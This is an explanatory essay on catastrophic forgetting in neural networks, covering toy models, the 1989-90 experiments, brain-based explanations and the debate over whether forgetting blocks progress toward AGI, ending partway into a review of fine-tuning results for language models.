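# Catastrophic forgetting and the argument that it blocks progress toward AGI

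## Why neural networks forget what they learned

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, happens when a neural network quickly loses much of its earlier ability while training on new material. A network that has mastered one task and then trains only on another can lose most of its skill at the first within a few passes through the new data. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. It is now the best-known obstacle to continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time while keeping and building on the old ones.

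People routinely learn new things without losing old skills. An accountant who learns a new tax code can still drive. Some researchers and commentators argue that AI systems will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities) until they can do the same. The strength of that argument depends on what a network loses, which kinds of training cause the loss, and how much of it can be prevented.

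### A model with two weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which store what it has learned. Gradient descent is the standard way to set them. A loss function measures how far the network's output for an example is from the target, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The calculation for each step uses only the current examples, so nothing in it protects what the network learned from earlier examples that are no longer included.

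A model with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, and Task B has the input (1, 1) and the target 0. With squared error as the loss, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error times its input, so a weight whose input is 0 does not change.

Training on A therefore moves only w₁, which climbs to 1, and the weights end at (1, 0). On B this model outputs 1 where it should output 0. Both of B's inputs are 1, so training on B lowers both weights equally until they sum to 0, at (0.5, −0.5). The model then solves B, but its output on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5, even though no example contradicted A.

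Nothing about the model made this loss necessary, because the weights (1, −1) solve both tasks exactly. Any pair of weights that sums to 0 solves B, and gradient descent stops at the nearest such pair, which is not the one that also suits A. A smaller step size would not help, since the model would only reach the same place more slowly. Going back and forth between the tasks does help:

| Training so far | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
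|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, A | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B, A, B | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, A | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining error on A, and the weights converge on (1, −1). *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that a network of realistic size that forgets one task while training on the next can also learn both if the training interleaves them, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting.

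Overlap between the two inputs causes the forgetting. A training step on B changes the output on A in proportion to this overlap, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Here it is 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. If B's input were (0, 1) instead, the overlap would be 0. Training on B would then change only w₂, and the output on A would stay at 1 whatever B's target was.

Overlap can also help a network generalise. After training on A alone, the model outputs 1 on the input (1, 1), which it has never seen. If B's target had been 1, this output would have been correct without any training on B. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), the psychologist Robert French attributed both generalisation and forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights. In a network with hidden layers (layers of units between input and output), overlap is mostly internal,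 because two inputs that look quite different may activate many of the same hidden units. Early remedies made these internal patterns sparser, so that fewer units responded to each input. French reported that they reduced forgetting but made the network worse at generalising to new examples.

Unlike real networks, the two-weight model loses ability smoothly as its weights change. French described "weight cliffs" in larger networks, where even a small change to the weights wrecks earlier learning. This surprised people at the time. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the many small changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones.

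### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

McCloskey and Cohen tested that hope on simple arithmetic. Their network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Twelve input units represented each of the two digits in a sum, and the other four represented the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of its twelve, so digits one apart, such as 1 and 2, shared two active units. This overlap was part of the design, as it is in most useful ways of encoding numbers.

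The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 "twos" facts alone. French reports that its accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20% within the first five trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

McCloskey and Cohen also compared their network with people, using a memory experiment from 1959. Participants memorised pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as dax–regal, and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. People still recall more than half of the first list after they have learned the second as well as they ever will. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got a single item of the second right, according to *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland,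 McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995). This contrast is why the network's forgetting was called "catastrophic".

In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) independently reached a similar result with networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. More oddly, they often got worse at telling studied items from new ones as learning went on. Ratcliff tried several modifications, including a network with some memory already built in and one with an added context signal, but none solved either problem.

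Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the arithmetic network and got the same collapse. Each set had 16 problems. The average number of ones problems answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after a single pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five passes. Changing the number of hidden units made no real difference. But they also found two things that complicate this result.

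One was that the old knowledge had not entirely gone. When ones problems came back into the training, the network recovered from 12.5% correct to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five, and it relearned them faster than it learned a comparable set of new problems. A test score of nearly zero can therefore overstate how much a network has lost. (Later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting is so shallow, French noted.)

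The collapse also depended on training in strict blocks. Schoolbooks don't drill the ones problems and then drop them for good, so Hetherington and Seidenberg phased new problems in and earlier problems out over five overlapping stages. Training on the ones problems ended with the fourth stage. After 2,730 further trials on other problems, the network still got 91% of the ones problems right.

This limits the 1989 result, though perhaps less than it seems to. The gradual schedule works because old problems keep appearing for a while, which amounts to replay, the practice of mixing stored or regenerated old examples into training on new ones. Replay helps only if someone still has the old examples, or can produce passable substitutes, and has the computing power to train on them again.

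Prior learning also affects forgetting. French described work from 1993 in which networks were first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain. Catastrophic interference then disappeared from later learning in that domain, apparently because new items resembled what the network had already learned. Arbitrary pairs like those in the memory experiment offer no such structure. The early experiments were thus close to the worst case, with small networks, little prior knowledge and sharp switches between sets. But van de Ven and colleagues cite two papers from 2013 showing that the problem persisted in modern deep networks, so it is not an artefact of old methods.

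### The stability–plasticity trade-off and how to score it

Any system that learns over time faces a tension between keeping what it has learned (stability) and being able to learn new things (plasticity). Suppose that training on B in the two-weight model stops halfway, at weights (0.75, −0.25). The output on A is then 0.75, better than the 0.5 it would have reached by the end of training, but the output on B is 0.5 when it should be 0. Along this path, performance on A gets worse as performance on B improves. The solution at (1, −1) lies off the path, which is why most research on continual learning looks for ways to steer training toward such points. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known attempt, makes the weights that matter most to earlier tasks harder to change.

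Researchers usually score forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks after a network has learned later ones. Suppose a network learns tasks 1 to T in order, and write R(j, i) for its test score on task i just after it has finished training on task j. Then:

BWT = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (R(T, i) − R(i, i)), summed over i = 1 to T − 1

Each term is the final score on a task minus the score right after the network learned it, so negative values mean forgetting. The addition facts form two tasks, with R(1, 1) = 100% and R(2, 1) = 0%, so backward transfer is −100 percentage points, the worst possible result. Positive values mean that later learning improved earlier skills, as when a mathematician understands an old theorem better after studying a new field. Van de Ven and colleagues call positive backward transfer especially hard to achieve in deep networks.

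A network that learns nothing has a backward transfer of exactly 0, because its performance never changes. A design that gives every task its own separate network also scores 0. It never forgets, but nothing it learns on one task helps with another. A backward transfer near zero is therefore a good result only if the network also learned the new tasks well and used a reasonable amount of memory and computation.

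### Forgetting, frozen weights and lost plasticity

Complaints that AI "cannot learn" tend to conflate several different failures. Forgetting, in the strict sense, happens only when further training changes a network's weights and damages something it had learned.

A deployed chatbot that does not recall yesterday's conversation has not catastrophically forgotten it, because the conversation never changed the model's weights and there was no learning to overwrite. According to the introductory essay *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, developers usually train a large language model, freeze it and ship it, and none of them yet updates the weights continuously from user data at scale. Saved notes can carry information from one conversation to the next, but they are stored outside the weights.

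Forgetting is one of several reasons for freezing a model after training. According to van de Ven and colleagues, training on new data alone would damage old abilities, and continuing to train on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results, so practitioners tend to retrain periodically from scratch on everything. Solving forgetting would not remove the practical obstacles to frequent updates. Another essay, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, notes that such updates are expensive and technically awkward, especially if each user has a different version.

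Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new after long training. Old learning interferes with new learning, the reverse of forgetting, and either problem can occur without the other. The two-weight model forgets half of task A but never loses plasticity, because gradient descent can bring it to a solution for B from any starting point. Van de Ven and colleagues report that deep networks trained on a long sequence of tasks can lose a substantial part of their ability to adapt. Researchers disagree about how serious this is in practice. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, common techniques such as layer normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network) and weight decay (steadily shrinking the weights) reduce it considerably, and some researchers think it comes largely from the abrupt task boundaries of laboratory tests. Continual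 backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units, is meant to prevent loss of plasticity, not forgetting.

Evidence about one of these failures is weak evidence about the others. A model that keeps its old skills through further training may still have weights that don't change after its release, and a system that updates every night may forget old skills or gradually lose the ability to learn new ones.

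Large language models can still learn from trillions of words on thousands of subjects, mostly because developers shuffle the data during pretraining, the long first phase of training. Any batch of examples is therefore likely to hold some legal prose, some chemistry and some computer code, so each step lowers the loss on a sample of the whole mixture. In the two-weight model, this is like minimising both tasks' losses together, ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₁ + w₂)². The only minimum of that sum, and so the only point where training can settle, is (1, −1), the solution that training on A and then B missed.

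Shuffling the training data reduces interference but does not eliminate it. A rare fact may appear once and then not again for a very long time, and training on other material can erode it in between. Subjects that recur often are better protected because the model keeps relearning them. This protection weakens when the mix of data changes, as it does in fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data). Experiments are needed to determine how much language models forget at that point.

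### How brains may avoid the problem

People encounter new things in long blocks, such as a new job or a new city, rather than in shuffled order, yet they mostly retain what they already knew. McClelland and colleagues' theory of complementary learning systems is still the most influential explanation.

They started with evidence from amnesia. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, badly impairs people's ability to form new memories of facts and events. It also erases recent memories while sparing old ones, and in severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. Two studies of rats showed the pattern more clearly. Damage to the hippocampus within a day of an experience left the animals performing at chance, while later damage did much less harm. Either the form or the location of the memory must have changed in the meantime.

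McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain learns with two systems. The hippocampus learns fast, storing a compressed version of each experience as a sparse pattern of activity, so that the patterns for even similar events overlap little. The neocortex, the brain's large outer sheet, learns slowly, through small changes to connections that many memories share. During rehearsal, quiet rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates its stored patterns. This reinstates the original activity in the neocortex and changes the connections there a little more each time, so old experiences are interleaved with new ones. Neuroscientists call this slow transfer consolidation. In terms of the two-weight model, the hippocampus stores task A and keeps presenting it while the neocortex learns task B.

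A simulation showed why a brain might need both fast and slow learning. It used a network that had already learned facts about plants and animals. The network then trained on one fact about sparrows, that they are birds, mixed in with the old facts. It gave appropriate answers to other questions about sparrows because it represented them much as it did robins and canaries. Penguins fit the existing pattern less well, since they are birds that swim and cannot fly. When the network trained on penguins alone, it learned about them quickly but came to treat all animals, and to some extent even plants, as swimmers that could not fly. When the penguin facts were mixed with the rest, it learned them much more slowly but with very little interference.

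The shared representations that let the network infer facts about sparrows also let learning about penguins disrupt what it already knew. McClelland and colleagues therefore preferred to keep the overlap in one system and add a second for fast learning, rather than prevent forgetting by making representations overlap less.

The theory fits the amnesia data well, and newer recordings support the part about replay. Van de Ven's lecture slides, *Forgetting in Brains and Machines* (2026), report that the replay of an activity pattern in the hippocampus predicts the pattern's later return. But brains also suffer from interference. French described rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They took as long to return to the 40-second interval as they had taken to leave it, as if they had never learned it before. Rats that learned both intervals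 in the same period switched between them easily. In people, *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) found catastrophic interference in learning movements under some conditions and none under others.

The stability–plasticity trade-off also seems to exist within the hippocampus. *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Marcos, 2026) reports experiments on mice in which weaker inhibition (the damping of some neurons by others) in the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus, helped the animals tell similar experiences apart later but made their memories more vulnerable to interference. Stronger inhibition made memories more stable but less distinct.

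In a 2026 modelling study in *Neuron*, Sebastian Onasch and colleagues simulated a network whose neurons each had several dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. According to SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from one team member's research cluster, context-dependent inhibition controlled which branches could change at any moment and protected the others. One neuron could therefore belong to several overlapping memories, each stored on a different branch, and learning a new one did not erase the rest. The simulated circuit could also recall a memory from partial input and use sound to distinguish images that were ambiguous on their own.

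Unlike replay, this mechanism protects old connections directly, without rehearsing them. It depends on a signal that identifies the circuit's current context, which the environment does not always provide. So far the mechanism exists only in simulation, and The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) noted in October that it still awaited experimental confirmation.

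## The argument that forgetting blocks general intelligence

People get better at a job by doing it, and the language models that companies deploy mostly do not. The claim that this will keep AI short of AGI often takes only a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it depends on. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence needs cumulative learning, in which new knowledge and skills keep building on earlier ones.
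2. Cumulative learning needs a system that can learn new things while keeping the old.
3. Networks trained by gradient descent overwrite the old when they learn the new.
4. No workaround makes up for the overwriting.

It follows that the present approach to AI will stop short of AGI.

Premises 1 and 2 set a requirement, and according to premise 3, a bare network does not meet it. The argument needs premise 4 because companies do not deploy bare networks. They can retrain a model every few months, save notes from its conversations or let it look things up. If any of these gives the whole system enough cumulative learning, the argument fails, even though the network inside still overwrites what it learned earlier.

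Premise 2 cannot require perfect retention, because people forget a lot. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, gives the example of its writer, who passed calculus 12 years earlier and expects to fail it now. But people mostly don't suddenly lose things they still use. Premise 3 therefore has to be that a network loses too much, too fast, for cumulative learning to get started. An experiment showing only that a network loses something does not establish that.

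Premise 3 is also the only premise about forgetting in the strict sense, and it could be replaced with the premise that companies freeze a model's weights on release. The argument would be very similar, because the deployed model would still not learn cumulatively, whether or not further training would have damaged it. Several prominent people who think continual learning is missing object to frozen weights, or to networks that learn too slowly or too narrowly, rather than to overwriting.

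### Less value, a missed definition or a dead end

People also draw conclusions of different strength from these premises. The mildest is that AI is worth less economically than its test scores suggest if it cannot learn on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) estimated that if AI progress had stopped completely in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had told him that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because data on office tasks is easy to collect. Patel's conclusion requires only a weak version of premise 4, in which workarounds may exist but are too clumsy to make a model a good employee.

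The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects even this. He told readers, in a line that Transformer quotes, that models stuck at roughly current levels without continual learning would still have a "transformational impact". One reason he gives in his reply to Patel, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is that once he has worked out how to make AI do a task, the task is done for good. Although the model has learned nothing, the user has learned a method that keeps working.

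A stronger conclusion is that a system without lasting learning does not count as AGI, however much money it makes. Whether this is true depends on how AGI is defined. Some definitions, including the one that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, require the ability to store new memories, which makes premise 1 true more or less by stipulation. Under such a definition, the conclusion predicts little about what the system can do, because a system that doesn't meet the definition could still transform an industry.

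The strongest conclusion is that no amount of scale or engineering will produce AGI without a new method of learning. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, came close to it in 2022 in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better*. He said that if a network cannot learn without "scrambling its brain" and starting from scratch, it is not really going to get there. The conclusion requires a strong form of premise 4 that covers untried workarounds as well as existing ones that may get cheaper. A list of failed workarounds could not fully establish that premise. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI disagrees outright. Transformer quotes his view that developers need only keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free".

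Even the strongest conclusion does not establish how hard the new method would be to find. Patel saw no obvious way to build continuous learning into current language models, yet he estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do.

### The case that overwriting is the obstacle

Transformer's article states premise 3 clearly. A model's knowledge is a snapshot of its weights, so teaching it something new changes the weights and overwrites what they held. According to the article, this is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the toy networks of the 1980s.

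The article then considers three workarounds. It compares retraining a model on all the old and new data to relearning how to drive before every attempt to learn parallel parking. It compares a chatbot that consults saved notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Developers can also attach a small set of new trainable weights to a frozen model, which the article likens to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. That works for minor changes, but no reasonable number of notes will turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Together, these points make a case for premise 4 on the grounds that retraining costs too much, saved notes do not add skill, and small additions cannot hold a large new skill.

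Premise 3 is overstated, though. New learning has to change the weights, but it need not destroy what they held, as training the two-weight model on alternating tasks showed. One reader commented below the article that developers can continue training an existing model with some older data mixed in, instead of starting from scratch. The article itself lists such mixing as a workaround. The dispute is therefore over how much forgetting remains after reasonable precautions, and how burdensome those precautions are.

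Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer about several unsolved problems besides overwriting. People still prepare the training data and package it for the model. The algorithms have to be carefully arranged to determine which parts of a model should change and when. When several learning systems run side by side, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Nobody has demonstrated an AI system that learns as people do, which Liu said would require it to gather its own training data from whatever happens to it, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and take in new information without overwriting the old.

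Only the last of those abilities concerns forgetting. Suppose a new clerk sends an invoice to the wrong department and gets a curt email back. To learn from it, she has to notice that it contains a lesson, decide whether the lesson is about invoices in general, that department or one irritable colleague, and then change the right habit. A network with perfect retention would still need somebody to turn the email into a training example. Liu accepts that systems must learn without overwriting, but he would not expect solving forgetting to be enough. When Google presented Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, he said it was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less".

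### Learning on the job

Patel formed his view while trying to build language-model tools for producing his podcast, on which he estimated he had spent more than a hundred hours. He asked models to make automatic transcripts more readable, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short, self-contained text tasks that should suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10.

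Patel found a 5 impressive for a machine but complained that it stayed at 5. A human editor who starts at that level notices small things, thinks about what the audience liked, adjusts how she works, and becomes very good after some months. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they learn this way, and less because of their raw intelligence.

Patel argued that users can teach a language model only by rewriting its instructions, and he compared this to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for the student after him. No set of notes would be good enough, because learning to play an instrument takes practice with feedback.

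Models do improve within a session. When Patel co-wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs of suggestions were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions, and its later suggestions got better. That improvement was lost when the session ended. Some tools try to carry improvements over by condensing a long session into a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this, but Patel found that afterwards it would often undo an improvement they had worked hard to reach, because the summary left out the reason for it.

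Patel does not mention catastrophic forgetting, and his account does not involve overwriting, because the preferences that disappeared at the end of each session had never been in the weights. His evidence supports premise 1, since he thinks cumulative learning is what makes an employee valuable, and premise 4, since notes and summaries did not work for him. Instead of premise 3, he relies on the fact that the model's weights do not change while he works with it. A network that never overwrote anything would have helped him only if someone had also trained it on his corrections.

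This is weak evidence because it consists of one user's ratings of models from the first half of 2025. Newer models start from a higher level, but that does not address his point, which was about improvement with practice.

A long reply posted below Patel's essay is more damaging to his argument. The commenter argues that simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for good results) would probably have solved his podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet packaged this as an easy feature. If so, his problems came from a missing product and are much weaker evidence of the technology's limits.

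Patel had considered reinforcement learning and thought it a poor substitute, since someone would have to build a practice environment for every small part of the job, which his editors had not needed. The reply is that the difference is one of degree, because people also try things, notice how they went and adjust. AI systems judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but both abilities were improving.

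The head of a leading AI developer has apparently expressed a similar view. In July 2026, a transcript of an investor meeting held in May began to circulate in China, attributing remarks to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. Feng (2026), in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported that the company did not confirm its authenticity. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reported that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. The exact wording deserves little weight because the transcript was produced by software and does not identify the speakers, as EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) notes.

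Liang's remarks agree with Patel's on almost every point. *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a collection published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Liang told investors that AI already outperforms people when given the complete context and instructions for a problem. He said it still cannot replace an employee because nobody can supply the complete context of a job, but that it could if it were able to spend two months at a company learning as a new hire does. His roadmap puts continual learning after today's agents and before AI that develops its own successors. In 李 and 温's account, he also called learning a problem rather than a technique and said it may take many methods to solve. In these remarks, Liang attributes AI's limitations to its inability to pick up what a workplace never writes down, not to overwriting.

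### Poor generalisation and slow learning

Transformer also describes Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, as agreeing with Patel. But in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he told Patel that the most fundamental problem with current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

He started from the puzzle that models do very well on hard tests while their economic effect lags far behind. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first. The session doesn't change the model's weights, and the first bug is still in the conversation, so this isn't forgetting, although it may look like it.

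Sutskever suspects that how companies choose training tasks is part of the explanation. Early training uses nearly all the available text, so developers have little to choose. For reinforcement learning, they have to choose particular tasks, and those who want good scores on release day may, without quite intending to, pick tasks that resemble the tests.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises every proof technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so. That student has an excellent memory but lacks the ability to apply what she knows to different work. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data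 and knows far less, but in his view knows it more deeply.

Sutskever thought that scaling up would not fix this, and that a hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything. He also wrote that "something important" would still be missing. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) discusses this remark and complains that he would not say what was missing. According to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever's New Playbook for AGI*, he expects AGI to begin as an extremely fast learner that masters jobs by doing them. That is a strong form of premise 1. But his diagnosis does not depend on premise 3, because a model could retain everything and still generalise badly.

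A more pessimistic argument measures the same gap in practice time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. A human professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, an assumption that strongly favors the machine, would have about 23 years of playing time and would therefore have learned more than 2,500 times faster.

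These critics treat general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data, so a large stock of slowly acquired, frozen skills does not qualify. Even granting that AI will learn continually, they conclude that AGI is far away because such a slow learner could not keep up with a changing world. AlphaStar's results may hint at this problem. Its win rate eventually levelled off, and some top players guessed that its few hundred possible opponents had played it often enough to learn how to beat it.

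The factor of 2,500 compares a network that had little besides records of other people's games with a person who had years of experience in seeing, planning and competing. It also matters less for tasks like StarCraft, where a computer can generate 60,000 years of practice, than for tasks like dealing with one firm's customers, where that much practice can't be generated. The reply below Patel's essay predicts that developers will get round slow learning by training on far more data than any person could take in and then deploying many copies of the result. It also predicts that AI will fully automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning from few examples.

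The same reply contains a calculation that should make anyone hesitate to build human-level efficiency into the requirements for AGI. It puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. Dividing one by the other gives:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

A system that learned as efficiently as a person, with the same amount of computation, could thus take in thousands of lifetimes of experience in one training run. It would probably be far above human level almost at once. Human efficiency may therefore be sufficient for something well beyond AGI, which is a poor reason to think it is necessary for AGI itself.

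### Sutton's case for constant learning

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, cares deeply about continual learning but does not think forgetting is a deep problem. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, recorded with his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, he objected to the term "continual learning". He said that all learning is continual and that it is strange for the field to treat it as a special case. According to the podcast's summary, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

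Richard Sutton has described forgetting as a real fault of current systems. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* lists both forgetting and the loss of the ability to keep learning among his complaints. The two statements are consistent if the fault lies in the standard training methods and not in neural networks themselves. Sutton, Dohare and colleagues take this view in their slides, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They argue that standard deep learning "does not work" for continual learning, but that better algorithms are not hard to find once researchers start looking. They regard replay as an admission that the standard methods have failed.

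So Sutton accepts premise 3 for the methods in common use but rejects it for gradient-trained networks in general. In the slides, "does not work" refers to loss of plasticity. Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton is a fellow, reports his group's view that human-level AI would require a solution to that problem. The cure for forgetting mentioned in Sequoia's summary relies on the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which Sutton's group developed to counter loss of plasticity, so "totally curable" is a prediction that needs separate evidence.

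He supports premise 1 with the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent knows is therefore an approximation, and the agent has to keep updating it as its circumstances change.

A toy example shows the reasoning. Suppose the world is the curve y = x², and the agent is so small that it can store only a straight line. Near x = 1 the best line is y = 2x − 1, and near x = 5 it is y = 10x − 25. No single line is good in both places. An agent that learned its line at x = 1 and then stopped learning would do worse and worse as it moved away along the curve, and more training at x = 1 would not have helped.

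The example also complicates premise 2. By the time the agent reaches x = 5, it has lost its old line, and its new one gives −15 at x = 1, where the right answer is 1. The usual measures would count this as severe forgetting. But if the agent never goes back, it has lost nothing useful, and keeping the old line would only have made its predictions worse. In a big world, a good learner has to discard some things and keep others, and the hard part is knowing which it will need again. A larger agent could store both lines and a rule for switching between them, so the strength of the hypothesis depends on how far the world exceeds the model's capacity. That is harder to judge for a model trained on trillions of words than for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

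Sutton thinks continual learning is only part of what is missing. In *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave in 2025, he also calls for world models, planning and systems that learn how to generalise.

### Learning that builds on earlier learning

Kanan told Quanta Magazine that learning without catastrophic forgetting is a prerequisite for AGI. But when asked in the same interview whether a complete solution to forgetting would let AI learn continuously, he said, "Not exactly." For him, the big open questions were how past learning makes future learning more efficient and how later learning corrects earlier learning.

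These answers are consistent, because retention can be necessary without being the hard part. Premise 1 requires learning that builds on itself, which retention alone does not provide. Kanan accepts the premises up to the third but thinks that even completely solving the problem it describes would leave most of the work undone.

He said bluntly that research had concentrated on forgetting anyway because students copy the set-ups of earlier papers and report small gains on the same measurements. In many experiments, a network receives 100,000 examples at a time, whereas a learner in real life meets new things one by one. Few researchers were measuring whether old learning helped with new. He and his former student Tyler Hayes did so on a series of analogical reasoning problems, and found much more transfer between tasks than in simple object recognition. Researchers who study mainly object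 recognition may therefore underestimate how much learning one task can help with another.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* goes further and doubts premise 3, at least for large models. According to the essay, the worst interference tends to occur near a network's output, so retraining the output layers often restores a seemingly lost ability fairly easily. Developers also train language models in several stages on very different kinds of data, which, according to the essay, would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. That is a fair point, but it shows only that developers can control forgetting in stages they plan and test themselves. A model that learned from whatever its users brought it would not have that protection.

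The essay finds current models weakest at cumulative learning. Someone who has learned hundreds of mathematical concepts will learn the next one faster. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they still cannot learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as that training might suggest. They can often learn a new task from examples in the prompt, but nobody has a general method for retaining what they learned for later use. The essay leaves open whether a combination of existing techniques will be enough or whether models need learning systems that work together across every timescale, as the brain's seem to. If existing techniques are enough, premise 4 is false as well.

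The essay is enthusiastic about continual learning but still questions premise 1. Continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but the model can still discover something new in that field, as models recently have. Premise 1 is most plausible for work that consists largely of adapting, such as settling into a job that nobody has fully described. It is much less plausible when the goal is a finished product that someone can check, such as a proof.

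## What large language models lose when they are trained further

Researchers can test premise 3, that networks overwrite what they learned earlier when they learn something new, directly on language models. They give a model a broad set of tests, train it on something new, and repeat the tests. Reported losses range from about one percentage point to more than thirty. Much of that variation comes from the training data and method, and some comes from how the researchers asked the test questions.

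### Five new tasks in a row

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment that many later papers cite. They took open models with between 1 and 7 billion weights and trained each on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines under constraints. During each task the model saw no examples from the earlier ones. The tests covered general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, which the five tasks did not teach. These are the average scores, in per cent, before the first task and after the last:

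| Model (about 7 billion weights) | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

The knowledge test, MMLU, offers four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. BLOOMZ and LLaMA fell to about that level, which looks like total loss, though both had started not far above it. BLOOMZ began at about 33%, the score a model would get if it could answer 11% of the questions and guessed the rest. The larger models in the study lost more than the smaller ones, mainly because they started with higher scores and finished at the same level.

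Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had already been trained on 52,000 varied instructions, forgot much less than LLaMA, which lost a lot during the first task. One possible reason is that LLaMA had never learned to follow instructions in general, so training on the first task, text simplification, taught it to treat any instruction as a request to simplify text.

The models also lost some of their bias toward stereotypes. Luo and colleagues measured how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, where 50% would mean no preference. BLOOMZ's rate fell from 65.8% to 60.6%.

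### Counting the answers that change

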